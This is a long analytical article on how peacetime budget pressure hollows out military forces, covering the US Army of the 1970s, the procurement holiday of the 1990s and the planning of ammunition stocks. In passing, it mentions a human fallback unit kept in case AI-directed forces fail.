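# Peacetime budget pressure and the hollowing of rarely used military capabilities

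## Readiness, force structure and what makes a force hollow

A hollow force is a military force that looks complete on paper but lacks the people, equipment, stocks or training to do its assigned mission. The phrase comes from the United States, where General Edward Meyer, then chief of staff of the Army, told a congressional committee in 1980 that the country had a "hollow Army". Officers and politicians have often used the phrase during budget squeezes since. It reflects a broader claim that armed forces short of money in peacetime keep their units but let the people, ammunition and skills behind those units dwindle, starting with whatever nobody expects to need soon.

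Force structure is the number and type of units a military keeps, whether or not it fills them. Readiness is the ability of existing units to do their assigned missions within a stated time. Many people use "readiness" more broadly, and *Defining Readiness*, a 2017 paper from the US Congressional Research Service, separates two uses. The narrow one takes the size and weapons of the force as given and covers only training and the condition of equipment. The broad one covers whether the military can do what the nation wants of it, which depends on nearly everything about the force. The Pentagon's official definition fits both, so two officials can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether there is a readiness crisis.

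### What a defense budget buys

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, divides its budget under a few headings. Military personnel covers service members' pay. Operation and maintenance covers training, fuel, repairs and daily running. Procurement covers weapons, vehicles and ammunition, and research and development funds future weapons. The Congressional Research Service's tables of the annual defense bills list military construction as a separate title.

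The defense request for fiscal year 2027 included $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, which Congress votes each year, and $350 billion in mandatory money, which it provides through other laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Procurement took $413.1 billion and research $343.7 billion. Together they made up 52.2% of the total in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request*, compared with 39.5% in 2024 and 43.2% in 1984, during the Reagan build-up. The Dallas Express, working from the Pentagon's budget books, put operation and maintenance at about $430.7 billion, leaving roughly $260 billion for military pay, construction and everything else.

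Analysts often treat operation and maintenance as the readiness money, partly because the Pentagon has to spend it sooner than procurement money. It is a rough proxy because it also pays for a cadet program in high schools and for managing real estate, as the Congressional Research Service points out, while ammunition sits under procurement. A government can therefore protect "readiness" in the budget and still run short of shells. The 2027 request adds a new label, "core readiness", for $190 billion of funding for such things as flying hours, large-scale combat training and equipment maintenance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports finding no statute or other Pentagon issuance that uses the concept. It also cites a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that US readiness had degraded over two decades.

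Suppose a government can afford 42,000 soldiers for its armored brigades. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) put an American armored brigade at 4,200 soldiers, so the government could fully staff ten. It could also spread the same soldiers across fourteen brigades of 3,000, each at about 71% of full strength, which would make the force look larger in any war plan that counts brigades.

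The brigade itself has 4,200 people and costs $500 million a year in 2017 dollars. When the Congressional Budget Office (2021) adds supporting units and a share of overhead to get a "fully supported" unit, the totals rise to 17,450 people and $2.61 billion a year. A planner can save a great deal by cutting among the 13,250 people outside the brigade without reducing the number of brigades.

Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst quoted in *Defining Readiness*, thought the real American problem of the 2010s was a force structure crisis, in which the services had more brigades, squadrons and ships than they had money to support. In his view, enlarging the military, which others proposed as a cure, would have made the problem worse.

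There is still a reasonable case for thinly manned brigades, because filling a unit takes less time than creating one. General John Pershing, who headed the Army after the First World War, argued that if the United States had had 25 or 30 organized and equipped divisions in the spring of 1917, even half-trained ones, each would have been many months ahead of the new divisions the Army had to build. How well his argument applies to the next war depends on how much time the Army has to prepare.

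### Ready for when, for what and with what

The standard vocabulary for that problem comes from *Military Readiness*, by the political scientist Richard Betts (1995). Betts observed that US forces had been unready for most of their wars and had suffered for it in the early battles, until the United States first made high peacetime readiness a policy during the Cold War. He proposed that nobody should call a force ready without answering three questions. The Army strategist Daniel Sukman discusses each in *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, his review for The Strategy Bridge.

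"Ready for when?" is about how much warning there will be. If leaders can count on months of warning, they can leave much of the force in the reserves at low strength. "Ready for what?" is about the kind of war. Sukman's example is the American force that went into Iraq in the early 2000s and then needed new doctrine and training for the insurgency there. "Ready with what?" (or "of what," as Sukman also puts it) is about which parts of the force must be on short notice, such as the ready brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division or the nuclear-armed submarines. In War on the Rocks' *Get Real on Military Readiness*, a former commander of US Fleet Forces Command complained that people usually treat readiness as a yes-or-no matter, without specifying a time or purpose.

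Betts also distinguishes between operational readiness, the ability to fight now or very soon, and structural readiness, the potential to become able in time. Galvin (2023), in *‘Just in Case’ versus ‘Just in Time’*, a teaching paper from the US Army War College, says that a force meets Betts's test for structural readiness if it can turn potential capability into actual capability within the time available. A division that needs 180 days to fill and train is structurally ready for a war that comes with 200 days' notice, but not for one that comes with 30. Betts also wrote about mobilization readiness, which Menrva Books' description of the book explains as the plans and arrangements that shorten the time needed to recreate a large military.

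The two kinds of readiness compete for money. Keeping a force at full efficiency uses up fuel, spare parts and people's energy, and hard training wears out equipment. President Eisenhower objected to readying the force for a fixed date because nobody had asked how many years the country would have to keep paying for it. In 2021, the heads of the US Air Force and Marine Corps drew on Betts to argue that the existing readiness model favored old equipment over preparation for a war with a great power, according to SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University.

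Galvin gives the example of an army that has fifteen brigades and war plans that call for ten. It can keep ten fully ready and let the other five become less ready, or it can spend the money on new equipment for the five and hold the ten at 80%, deployable in 30 days. Galvin rightly says the choice depends on how likely a fight is and how soon it might come. A low level of readiness therefore doesn't prove neglect.

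### What counts as hollow

The most widely used definition of a hollow force comes from the Congressional Research Service's *A Historical Perspective on “Hollow Forces”* (February 2012). It applies the term to forces that "appear mission-ready but, upon examination, suffer from shortages" of people, equipment or maintenance, or that have gaps in their training. A force must therefore both have such deficiencies and appear ready despite them. In 2011 Robert Gates, a former secretary of defense, described how a military becomes hollow. Leaders cut a percentage from everything, which "maintains force structure on paper" but leaves units short of training, maintenance and people.

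In the US Army, a commander reports four readiness ratings, for people on hand, equipment on hand, the condition of the equipment, and training. Each runs from 1 (best) to 4, and the overall rating is usually the worst of the four, though the commander may adjust it. Betts found the scale crude because a unit with 90% of its people got the same top mark as a full one, while a unit with 89% dropped a grade. Galvin adds that a "zero defects" culture tempts officers to misreport.

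On this definition, a small force is not hollow. A country with three full brigades and plans for three may have less power than it wants, but its list of units is accurate. An obsolete force is not necessarily hollow either, because its crews may be complete and well trained even if their tanks are outmatched. During the 1990s, the Pentagon protected its operating money and bought few new weapons. Critics also called the resulting force hollow, but the Congressional Research Service judged that the word did not fit because the decade had nothing like the personnel failures of the 1970s. The distinction matters in practice because procurement money can replace old tanks but does not supply the crews that an undermanned force needs.

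A deliberately part-filled force is harder to tell from a hollow one, because both can have the same number of unfilled positions. The difference is whether the war plan is based on the number of personnel the unit actually has. From the 1980s until 2001, the US Army openly manned, equipped and trained its units at different levels, a system that the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Sustainable Readiness Model (SRM)* calls tiered readiness. A Cato Institute analysis suggested that the experience of the 1970s may support tiering.

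Some writers would rather drop the term. Griese (2016), in *Hollow Force, Hollow Metaphor*, compared the services' annual statements to Congress for 2013 to 2015 and found that leaders used "hollow" for different things and never defined it. This criticism fairly describes how generals talk to Congress, but it applies less to the 2012 wording, which Griese himself adopts.

*Preventing a Hollow Army* (Diven, 2012) contains a different confusion. It tests for hollowness using seven factors from a 1996 study of the post-Vietnam force, among them low public support, declining pay and poor morale, and concludes that the Army of 2012 was not hollow because several of the seven were absent. But most of these factors are causes of hollowness in one particular case. An army could have public support, good pay and high morale and still have almost no ammunition.

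### Three hard cases

A cadre unit keeps a core of officers and sergeants in peacetime and takes in everyone else on mobilization, when the state calls up and trains its reserves. If planners openly allow six months to fill it, the unit can be nearly empty without being hollow, provided that its mission begins in month seven or later and that the people and equipment to fill it exist. It can become hollow without any change to the unit itself, for example if a new war plan needs it on day 30 or the list of reservists goes out of date. The units that the US Army "zeroed out" in the 1970s looked similar, but the Army kept them on the books in the hope that manpower would turn up later. It had no date for filling them, so nobody could have checked whether they would be ready when a war plan needed them.

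A unit with all its people, working equipment, good training and only three days of ammunition could earn the top mark in all four of the Army's ratings. The 2012 definition doesn't mention ammunition either, unless one stretches "equipment" to cover it, so a usable definition has to include stocks. Three days of ammunition may be ample for a raid, but in a war that planners expect to last months, the unit is hollow from the fourth day unless a depot or factory can resupply it by then. An inspector therefore has to check the depot too. Congress has not consistently required reporting on stocks. It added equipment stored near likely war zones to the Pentagon's regular readiness report, removed it in the defense act for 2017, and by 2026 the law required it again.

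The third unit is trained and supplied but has no way to reach the war. Sukman, citing Betts, describes a brigade at the highest level of operational readiness that cannot deploy within 90 days because there are too few aircraft and ships, and calls it a waste of money. The larger force is better described as hollow than the brigade is, because it is committed to providing a brigade overseas and can't deliver one. The brigade itself is missing nothing, and the problem would disappear if it were stationed where the fighting will be. Adding up the ratings of individual units won't reveal this problem. Sukman makes the same point about training, since a brigade whose platoons and companies have all trained may never have practiced together as a brigade.

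Readiness ratings can also understate what a unit can do. Hull (2026), in *Ready or Not*, recalls serving in 1991 with a Marine reserve company that went into Kuwait short of officers, with men drawn from several other units and old radios taped into racks made for newer ones. It would have rated low, but it did its job. Hull offers this as an anecdote, and one company's success doesn't show that the ratings are worthless. They are, however, only evidence about a unit's chances.

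### Five things that can go missing

The most familiar loss is of qualified people. A unit keeps its flag, headquarters and place in the war plan, but many of its posts are empty or filled by people without the right experience. Personnel ratings will show this if they are reported honestly.

Stocks are the ammunition, spare parts and equipment that a military stores for use only in war. They can shrink for years without affecting parades, exercises or peacetime patrols.

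A force also relies on people outside its standing units: part-time soldiers, former soldiers whom the state can recall, and civilians whom it could draft. They fill the cadre units and later replace the dead and wounded. If these people are no longer available, every unit that depends on them becomes hollower at once, though its monthly report does not change.

A unit can lose skill even when all its people are still in place. A crew that hasn't fired, flown or maneuvered with neighboring units for two years fills as many places on the roster as one that did so last week. Training ratings are meant to detect this, but they have the weakness that Sukman identified at the higher levels.

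Finally, a military can lose a whole capability, such as a type of specialist unit together with its school and equipment. Disbanding the unit openly leaves no hollow unit behind, but the force as a whole is still hollow if its war plans assume that somebody will do that unit's work. Rebuilding a lost capability, called regeneration, then starts from about where Pershing's new divisions did in 1917.

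The Pentagon's list of ten "strategic readiness dimensions" covers many of the same areas, with entries for sustainment, mobilization, human capital and force structure alongside operational readiness. The five losses are easiest to miss in a rarely used capability, one whose value shows only in a war or an emergency. A human fallback unit, made up of people a state keeps to act if an automated force of AI-directed soldiers or police fails or has to be shut down, would be such a capability because it would have no visible work in an ordinary year. It could keep its name and headquarters for decades while its stocks, its replacements and its practice at working without the machines dwindled.

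## The American hollow force of the 1970s

By the end of the Vietnam War, the American public had lost patience with military spending. Defense spending fell by 31% after inflation between 1969 and 1975, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The budgets for fiscal years 1974 and 1975 rose in dollars but fell in real terms because prices rose faster, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Solid growth returned only with the 1977 budget, which rose 5% in real terms.

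Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Hollow Force That Was* (1994), which assembles fifteen years of Air Force statistics, places the largest budget cuts in the early and middle 1970s and the worst problems in the late 1970s, when budgets were low but stable. Anyone who judged the forces by the current year's budget would therefore have missed the coming problems.

### Pay and recruits after the draft

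When the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, the services had to compete with civilian employers on pay. They had prepared by raising base pay by 61% between 1969 and 1973, but inflation then eroded its value. The Congressional Research Service calculates that by 1980, base pay was almost 20% lower in real terms than at the end of fiscal year 1972.

The raises also did too little for experienced soldiers. The Pentagon had aimed them at new recruits, assuming that anyone with ten years of service would stay for the pension at twenty. By 1973 a sergeant with many years in the Army earned only about 30% more than a newly enlisted soldier. Even so, a junior soldier with a small family had an income below the official poverty line in 1979, and the Army's grocery stores reportedly took in almost $10 million in food stamps that year.

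Washington also spent less on recruiting. Jones (2012), in *A “Hollow Army” Reappraised*, traces part of the problem to the Ford administration's budget for 1977, which cut enlistment bonuses from $72 million to $29 million and trimmed advertising. Officials thought recruiters had enough money, perhaps too much, so the cuts seemed safe. Congress had meanwhile ended the Vietnam-era G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education, and the number of young men was shrinking.

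The Army stayed within 1% of its authorized strength for almost six years without a draft, but it ended fiscal year 1979 with 15,444 fewer soldiers than Congress had authorized. (The Congressional Research Service reports that the Army missed its recruiting goal by 15,000 that year. That is a different measure, but the numbers are so similar that the two may have been confused.) The Navy was short 20,000 petty officers, its equivalent of sergeants.

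Recruiters responded by lowering their standards and seeking out 17-year-olds without high school diplomas, and the Army's recruiting command faced charges of cheating. In 1980 only half of the recruits had finished high school. The Army discharged 40% of its late-1970s recruits for indiscipline or unsuitability before they completed a first enlistment.

The services sorted recruits by their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, from Category I at the top to Category IV, the lowest they could accept. In fiscal year 1980, 31% of all recruits fell into Category IV. The Air Force's share peaked at 9%, so the other services must have taken a great many. For several years the services did not know how many they were taking, because the version of the entrance test introduced in 1976 had a calibration error that inflated weaker applicants' scores. The Pentagon acknowledged the error only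 in 1980. By then, recruiters had accepted people who would have failed a properly scored test, and official reports had overstated the quality of recruits.

### Sixteen divisions without the soldiers

During this squeeze the Army went from 13 active divisions to 16. Historians usually credit the decision to General Creighton Abrams, the chief of staff from 1972 until his death in 1974. Jones attributes it to the Ford administration in fiscal year 1975 and mentions Abrams only for the "Total Force" policy of 1973, which made the active Army dependent on its reserves. The Stimson Center's *An Un-Hollow Force* says that the Army itself made the choice, and that Meyer left this out when he complained to Congress. These accounts differ mainly about who was to blame, and they could all be partly true. The Army got no extra soldiers for the new divisions, since the Ford administration did not ask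 for a higher personnel ceiling and Congress did not offer to pay for one.

A hypothetical army has 100 soldiers, and a full company needs 50: ten for headquarters and supplies, and 40 to fight in four squads of ten. The army can fill two companies, with eight squads in total. If it forms three, it needs 30 people for headquarters and supplies, which leaves 70 for twelve squads. It can put five or six soldiers in each squad, or fill seven squads and leave five empty. Going from two companies to three therefore cuts the number of fighters from 80 to 70.

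If one of the three companies is stationed on a dangerous border and kept full, the other two have 50 soldiers between them. Each needs ten for its headquarters, which leaves 30 fighters for eight squads, so five of the squads are empty. The U.S. Army did something similar when General Bernard Rogers, Meyer's predecessor as chief of staff, decided to keep the forces in Europe above full strength, knowing that this would leave units in the United States short of soldiers.

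To find people for the new divisions, the Army cut its active support units and counted on reserve units to replace them in a war. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, found in 1977 that the planning had been poor. More than a year after they were formed, some of the new units still lacked the mix of people and equipment they needed to train effectively.

The Army could have kept fewer divisions and filled them. One explanation for why it didn't, from the Congressional Research Service, is that it had commitments in Europe, Korea and Panama and worried about possible wars in the Middle East. War plans of the time also tended to compare the number of units on each side, which favored having many thinly filled divisions over fewer full ones. Pershing's case for half-trained divisions would have justified the policy if the Army had expected many months of warning, but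 its plans for Europe allowed for about one month.

### Meyer before the subcommittee

Meyer used the famous phrase during a quarrel between Congress and President Jimmy Carter over the 1981 defense budget. The House Armed Services Committee had recommended $5.1 billion more than Carter wanted, and he and his secretary of defense, Harold Brown, had written to the Senate to object. Samuel Stratton, a Democrat who chaired one of the House committee's subcommittees, took the letters as an insult. On 29 May 1980 he called in the service chiefs to ask whether the administration had listened to them.

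During the questions, Representative Sonny Montgomery said that an armored division he had just visited at Fort Hood, Texas, had 12 tanks in each company instead of 17. Meyer confirmed this and explained that the forces in Europe, Panama and Korea were at full strength, but the tactical forces in the United States were about 17,000 soldiers short. Anywhere in the country except in the 82nd Airborne Division, he said, "you will find companies and platoons which have been zeroed out".

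This fairly narrow claim concerned missing soldiers in units at home. The *Washington Post* put the hearing on its front page the next morning, and Jones complains that the article combined remarks from different parts of the testimony. One of them, on how slowly the Army was getting new weapons, was Meyer's reply to a congressman's leading question. Meyer recalled years later that he had been willing to resign over the episode and that Brown had dismissed the idea.

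### How many divisions were unready

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army rated six of its ten divisions in the United States and one of its four in Europe "not combat-ready" in 1979. *The “Readiness” Roller Coaster* (McCleary, 2013) gives the same figure for the United States but says three of the four divisions in Europe were unfit to meet the Soviet threat. *The Hollow Force* (Kochems, Carafano and Gentilli, 2006) says Meyer warned Carter that only four of the Army's sixteen divisions were truly ready for war. In a 1988 interview, Meyer recalled telling Carter that the Army had enough people for four of twelve divisions.

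Accounts repeat the figure of four ready divisions but give different totals. Four of the ten divisions in the continental United States has the best support, since a book by the journalist James Kitfield also gives it. "Four of sixteen" could also be right only if every division stationed elsewhere was unready, including the one in Korea, but Meyer told Congress that his forces there were at full strength. There is no transcript of Meyer's meeting with Carter at Camp David in November 1979. Carter wrote in his diary only that the chiefs were generally pleased and spoke of 15 years of neglect before his presidency.

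One of four is the safer figure for unfit divisions in Europe. McCleary gives no source for his figure of three. His passage covers much the same facts as the earlier Congressional Research Service account, but misstates the 40% of *recruits* whom the Army discharged as 40% of its *soldiers*. He may have similarly misread "one of four unfit" as "one of four fit", though this is only a guess. Meyer also told a House subcommittee in February 1980 that the units stationed abroad were in excellent condition. General Frederick Kroesen, who commanded the Army in Europe, complained later that year that it was "obsolescent", but this suggests old weapons more than a shortage of soldiers.

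In January 1979 Meyer, then in charge of the Army's operations and plans, told officers at its staff college that the Army had replaced a rating system nobody believed. The new system measured more things, and most active units had dropped by one grade. Jones, who had the briefing declassified, rightly concludes that the 1979 ratings should not be compared with earlier ones. But Meyer also said that people saw the old ratings as too high, so the lower grades may reflect shortages that had existed for years. The new system also cannot explain the shortage of 15,444 soldiers, which the Army counted separately.

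### Whether the Army was really hollow

In 1994 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that much of what people knew about the hollow force rested on anecdotes, which the press had sensationalized. Jones, who teaches at the Army War College, quotes this finding and argues that, in an election year, a service chief who wanted more money and a Congress hostile to Carter turned an uneven record into a story of national neglect.

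The anecdotes were certainly not a fair sample. Newspapers reported that the *Canisteo*, a Navy oiler, could not deploy because its engine room lacked experienced people, and that a fighter wing had failed a mobilization test because only 23 of its 66 F-15s were fit for their missions. The F-15 was a bad guide to the condition of everything else because it was a new aircraft with a troublesome engine, and mechanics were stripping parts from one F-15 to repair another at eight times the average rate.

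However, there is better evidence, some of it from the Congressional Budget Office itself. In *Trends in Selected Indicators of Military Readiness*, Singer (1994) told Congress on the office's behalf that 66% of Air Force aircraft had been fit for their missions in 1980, compared with 87% in 1993. For Navy and Marine Corps aircraft, the share rose from 59% to 71%. Air & Space Forces Magazine found that the accident rate for Air Force fighter and attack aircraft rose sharply in 1978 and 1979, and that total flying hours reached their low point in 1978. These numbers show that the problems extended beyond a few unlucky ships and squadrons, though they don't prove that the United States would have lost a war.

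Some popular statistics deserve less trust. The Heritage Foundation's *Shortchanging Military Readiness* claimed in 1983 that less than 40% of all divisions, air squadrons and ships were fully or substantially ready in 1980, but Jones could find no source for the figure. Aggregate ratings are also a poor basis for such claims. Singer noted that a smaller share of Marine units reported the top two grades in the early 1990s than in 1980, although senior officers widely agreed that readiness had improved greatly in between.

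Jones's best evidence is what Meyer said before May 1980. In June 1978 he told Congress that the units due to reinforce Europe in the first 30 days were in reasonably good condition. In February 1980 he estimated that meeting all of the Army's requirements would cost another $2.0 billion that year and $2.7 billion the next, most of it for new equipment. New equipment would not fix a shortage of soldiers, so Meyer was evidently worried about more than that shortage, and he may have found it a useful argument for meeting the Army's other needs.

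Jones is less convincing when he attributes the shortage of soldiers to a changed labor market rather than a lack of funding. He himself describes the cut in bonuses, and pay had fallen behind prices for seven years, losing almost a fifth of its value. The labor market is therefore only part of the explanation.

The 1978 testimony also weakens his argument. Meyer said that, with four to eight days of warning, the Army could have 12 or 13 active divisions in Europe within 30 days. Four were already there, so eight or nine had to come from elsewhere, nearly all of them from the ten in the United States. A year later the Army rated only four of those ten combat-ready. On paper, about half of the reinforcements would have arrived late or gone to war short of people. A division with a bad rating can still fight, and the new rating scale makes the comparison less certain, but the gap between what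 the plan required and what the units could do was large enough that "hollow" seems a fair word for the reinforcing divisions.

The divisions in Europe, by contrast, had enough people but not enough ammunition, fuel and other supplies to carry out the war plan, according to studies from the Ford years that Jones cites. They were supposed to hold a line until help came from the United States and then join a counterattack. Carter's administration raised spending on war reserves in Europe, which is one reason to doubt that he simply neglected the Army.

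Some defenders of the label claim much more. Robert Scales, a retired general and historian whom McCleary quotes, said the Army "broke" for lack of readiness in 1950, 1979 and 1993. Including 1993 weakens his claim, because readiness that year was high by historical standards, according to Singer's figures.

### The money that did not fall

Relative to the size of the force, operation and maintenance funding kept growing faster than inflation after Vietnam, which suggests that the Pentagon did not simply underfund daily operations. From 1976 to 1981, this funding rose by 30% in real terms. Funding for procurement and research together rose by 43% over the same period, and critics accused the Pentagon of buying new weapons for units that it could not keep running. The Congressional Budget Office thought the underlying problem might be that the country had taken on more commitments than its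 defense budget could support, and so could not fund both readiness and new weapons.

Readiness suffered while the account meant to pay for it was growing, partly because the worst shortage was of people, who are paid from a different account. Operating costs also tend to rise faster than general inflation, so a growing budget may buy no more training or repairs than it did the year before, and oil prices made this worse in the 1970s. Funding for individual items can also shrink while the total grows. Air Force funding for spare parts, for example, recovered from a low in 1974 and then fell again after 1977. The Pentagon also changed what it counted as operation and maintenance so often that, the Congressional Research Service warns, tracking consistent categories requires rebuilding the figures in great detail. The 30% figure is therefore a weak measure of what the units received.

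Much of the hollowing happened without anybody voting for it. Congress cut military pay by 20% in real terms by approving raises that were smaller than inflation. Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly argues that the harm from any one cut to recruiting, aircrew training or spares is hard to demonstrate.

The episode only partly supports the idea that governments first cut whatever has no visible use in peacetime. The Army protected the divisions that faced the Soviet Union and North Korea, along with the 82nd Airborne, which it might have needed within days. Units it would need later had shortages, and the reserves had worse ones. But spending on weapons research and procurement grew fastest, even though it had no immediate use either.

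### The recovery after 1980

The recovery began under Carter. He requested real growth of 5.4% for 1981, and Meyer later acknowledged that the Army got a "big plus up" that year. President Ronald Reagan then spent much more. The Congressional Budget Office found that defense budgets grew faster in the early 1980s than in any comparable peacetime period since the Second World War.

Recruit quality improved first. Congress raised military pay by 11.7% in 1980 and 14.3% in 1981, or about 28% before inflation. Meyer had given the recruiting command to General Maxwell Thurman in November 1979, and Thurman rebuilt its advertising with help from consultants whom a Carter appointee had found. The services also offered money for college, which was the main reason the highest-scoring recruits gave for enlisting. The permanent program of this kind, the Montgomery G.I. Bill, deserves less credit than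 it sometimes gets, because Congress passed it in 1984, after most of the improvement had happened. High civilian unemployment in the early 1980s probably helped too, since Air Force re-enlistments had tended to rise when jobs were scarce.

Equipment took longer to recover because spare parts reach the warehouse two to three years after Congress pays for them. In the Air Force, improvements in the condition of aircraft also seemed to lag improvements in the experience of mechanics by two to four years. Discipline was slow to recover too, and the Air Force's rates of courts-martial and other punishments peaked only in the early 1980s, after the pay raises had begun.

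| Measure | Before | After | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits in the lowest acceptable test category | 31% (1980) | 8% (1983) | 3 | Congressional Research Service |
| Navy surface ships free of serious equipment failures | 44% (1981) | 81% (1987) | 6 | Singer |
| Navy and Marine Corps aircraft fit for their missions | 59% (1980) | 73% (1987) | 7 | Singer |
| Air Force flying hours per year | 3.1 million (1978) | 3.5 million (1985) | 7 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

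The weapons associated with the Reagan buildup were largely products of the 1970s, a decade supposedly marked by neglect. In 1979 the Army had 15 new systems in development, including the tank that became the M-1. The first could enter production that year and the last in 1984. Speeding up this schedule would have required about five times as much procurement money over the same period, and several of the designs still had serious faults.

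The Army also took fewer soldiers from some units to fill others, a practice that had kept soldiers from training together for long. It adopted a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, which gave training a clearer purpose. Nobody has a good way to separate the effects of these reforms from those of the money. By 1985 recruits were far better than in 1980, but most measures of unit performance had improved only modestly.

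### The opposite choice in the 1990s

By the 1990s many of the officers who had commanded companies in the hollow Army were running the services. Singer observed that they had dealt with its problems firsthand, and that the need to protect readiness was widely accepted in the Pentagon. When budgets fell again after the Cold War, the Pentagon responded differently than it had in the 1970s. It cut the number of people, and in 1993 the Clinton administration planned for about 1.4 million on active duty, down from 1.6 million in the previous plan. It then protected the money for daily operations and bought far fewer weapons.

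The Pentagon repeated this choice every year. Its long-range plans showed operating costs leveling off, but the actual costs kept rising. Before each budget went to Congress, the Pentagon therefore added money for operations and took most of it from weapons purchases. Suppose a defense budget is flat at 100, with 40 for operations, 20 for weapons and 40 for everything else. If operating costs rise by 3% a year and the weapons budget absorbs the increase, after five years operations will take about 46 and weapons will get about 14. That is a cut of nearly a third that nobody planned at the start. Procurement stayed just below $45 billion a year from 1994 to 1998, while the date for reaching the official target of $60 billion kept moving later. People called this the "procurement holiday". At its lowest, procurement was about half of its mid-1980s peak.

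The phrase "hollow force" was back in use by 1993, long before there was much evidence for it. That year Senator John McCain published the service chiefs' worries as *Going Hollow*, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) recalled the unfilled posts and the shortages of parts and ammunition of the 1970s, while acknowledging that a comparison with that decade might seem far-fetched. The Pentagon put Meyer himself in charge of a task force on the subject, which reported in 1994 that readiness was acceptable in most of the areas it could measure.

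Singer called the forces of 1994 "far from hollow". Operation and maintenance spending was about $48,000 per person on active duty, above its 1980s peak after adjusting for inflation, and two-thirds of the recruits in 1993 were high school graduates with above-average test scores. But Army tank crews drove well below their planned mileage in 1993 and 1994, and spending per square foot on the upkeep of buildings and runways was about 25% below its average since 1980. Singer expected such upkeep to be among the first things to suffer when money for operations ran short. He couldn't tell whether the low spending was an early sign of trouble or a sensible refusal to repair bases that the Pentagon was about to close.

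The Army kept its 1970s habit of leaving many units below full strength in peacetime, so when it sent troops to Haiti or Bosnia, it had to fill the departing units with people from other units. McCain's concerns in 1993 also included munitions purchases, which the policy of protecting operating money did not cover.

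## Ammunition stocks cut to pay for other things

Ammunition had little protection from the cuts of the 1990s. But planners had also decided after the Cold War that they needed far less of it, so a smaller stockpile did not by itself show neglect.

### How planners set the requirement

*Defense Ammunition* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), describes how the American services decide what ammunition to stock. The national strategy sets out which wars to prepare for, and the Pentagon's planning guidance supplies general assumptions about them. Each service estimates what its commanders would need to achieve their objectives against the expected enemy, taking into account what it can transport, and adds enough to leave a reserve after the war. It then adds what it needs for training and testing.

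In simplified form, an army's requirement for artillery shells is the number of howitzers multiplied by the shells each fires per day and the days of fighting. An army that plans to fight with 300 howitzers, each firing 100 shells a day for 60 days, needs 1.8 million shells. If it plans instead for 200 howitzers, each firing 80 shells a day for 30 days, it needs only 480,000. No single assumption fell by more than half, but the requirement fell by 73%. The same stock of 1.5 million shells would go from 300,000 too few to about a million too many.

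The real requirement fell by almost exactly as much. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States switched from planning for a global war to planning for two nearly simultaneous regional wars. The Army's war reserve requirement dropped 74%, from 2.5 million tons in fiscal year 1992 to 650,000 tons in 1994. The Army needed 82% fewer pods for its multiple rocket launchers and 61% fewer of one important type of 155 mm shell. According to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, planners had Iraq and North Korea in mind and expected the wars to be fairly short.

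That was a sensible answer to Betts's question "ready for what?", and recent experience supported it, since American forces had used only 10% of the ammunition stocked for the 1991 Gulf War. But the requirement depends on how long planners assume the war will last, which they can't know. If the war in the example lasts 120 days, the army runs out of shells after a month, even though it met its requirement.

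### A ship against a missile in a bunker

Once a service knows what ammunition it needs, it has to weigh that purchase against everything else it wants to buy. Ammunition tends to lose, according to CSIS, because an aircraft, ship or armored vehicle serves for about 30 years and helps deter potential enemies, who can see it. A missile stays in a bunker until there is a war or it expires. Munitions have therefore often been a "bill payer", the Pentagon's term for an account that officials cut to fund a higher priority.

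A hypothetical navy has $5 billion to spend and plans to buy two ships for $4.4 billion and 300 missiles at $2 million each. The shipyard then announces that the ships will cost $200 million more. The navy can cover the increase by buying 200 missiles instead of 300. It can't buy part of a ship, and cancelling a whole one would eliminate jobs and leave a gap that every admiral would notice. With fewer missiles, the fleet looks the same, and next year's negotiations start from 200. If it keeps buying 200 a year, after ten years the navy will be 1,000 missiles short of its original plan without anyone having decided on that shortfall.

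The navy's choice to buy ships first makes some sense, because warships usually take longer to build than missiles. It can buy the missiles when war looks likelier, but this only works if the factories can speed up production in time.

Since 1977 the Army has managed most of the ammunition of all the services, but the office responsible regularly got less money than it requested to look after it, partly because the Army had other needs. GAO found that inspections had fallen far behind. The office's database listed about 6,600 lots as overdue for inspection, while records it considered more accurate showed about 68,000. In March 1995 the depots could not issue 29% of the services' top-priority wartime items, because the items needed repair or inspection or were beyond fixing. Congress set a legal minimum for this spending in 1995, and the office used the money to complete a full count of its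 stock that year.

### What the auditors recommended

During the Reagan buildup, GAO, Congress's own auditor, reviewed the ammunition requests for fiscal year 1987. Its report, *Defense Budget* (1986), recommended large cuts, and the appropriations committees made most of them.

| Request for fiscal year 1987 | Cut that the auditors recommended | Cut that the committees made |
|---|---|---|
| Army ammunition | $624.7 million | $359.1 million |
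| Air Force ammunition | $621.6 million | $373.6 million |
| Navy ammunition | $248.3 million | $153.5 million |
| Marine Corps ammunition | $151.1 million | $110.1 million |
| Army production base | $177.6 million | $146.8 million |

The committees made about three-fifths of the recommended cuts to ammunition, but more than four-fifths of the recommended cut to the production base, which supports ammunition manufacturing. This reduced the Army's request for the production base by 41%. Such a cut can do more lasting harm than a cut to a year's orders, because it affects how fast the country can replace ammunition. It can still be justified if, for example, a factory project is running late and may not be able to spend the money that year. The auditors were also looking for unused funds from earlier years.

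In 1996 the US military's ammunition stockpile weighed more than 5 million tons and was worth about $80 billion. An estimated $31 billion of it was excess, including $22 billion of ammunition that still worked. The Army had 517 times as much .30-caliber carbine ammunition as it needed. The Marine Corps had about 3 million cartridges that fitted only a machine gun it no longer owned.

The Pentagon objected to the way GAO defined excess. The auditors counted as excess everything beyond the needs of two regional wars plus, in most cases, seven years of training and testing. The Pentagon also allowed for stocks that it kept for economic reasons or unforeseen events, so it would have called much less of the stockpile excess. The auditors answered that they weren't proposing to destroy everything above the requirement, and that the services should share it before buying more.

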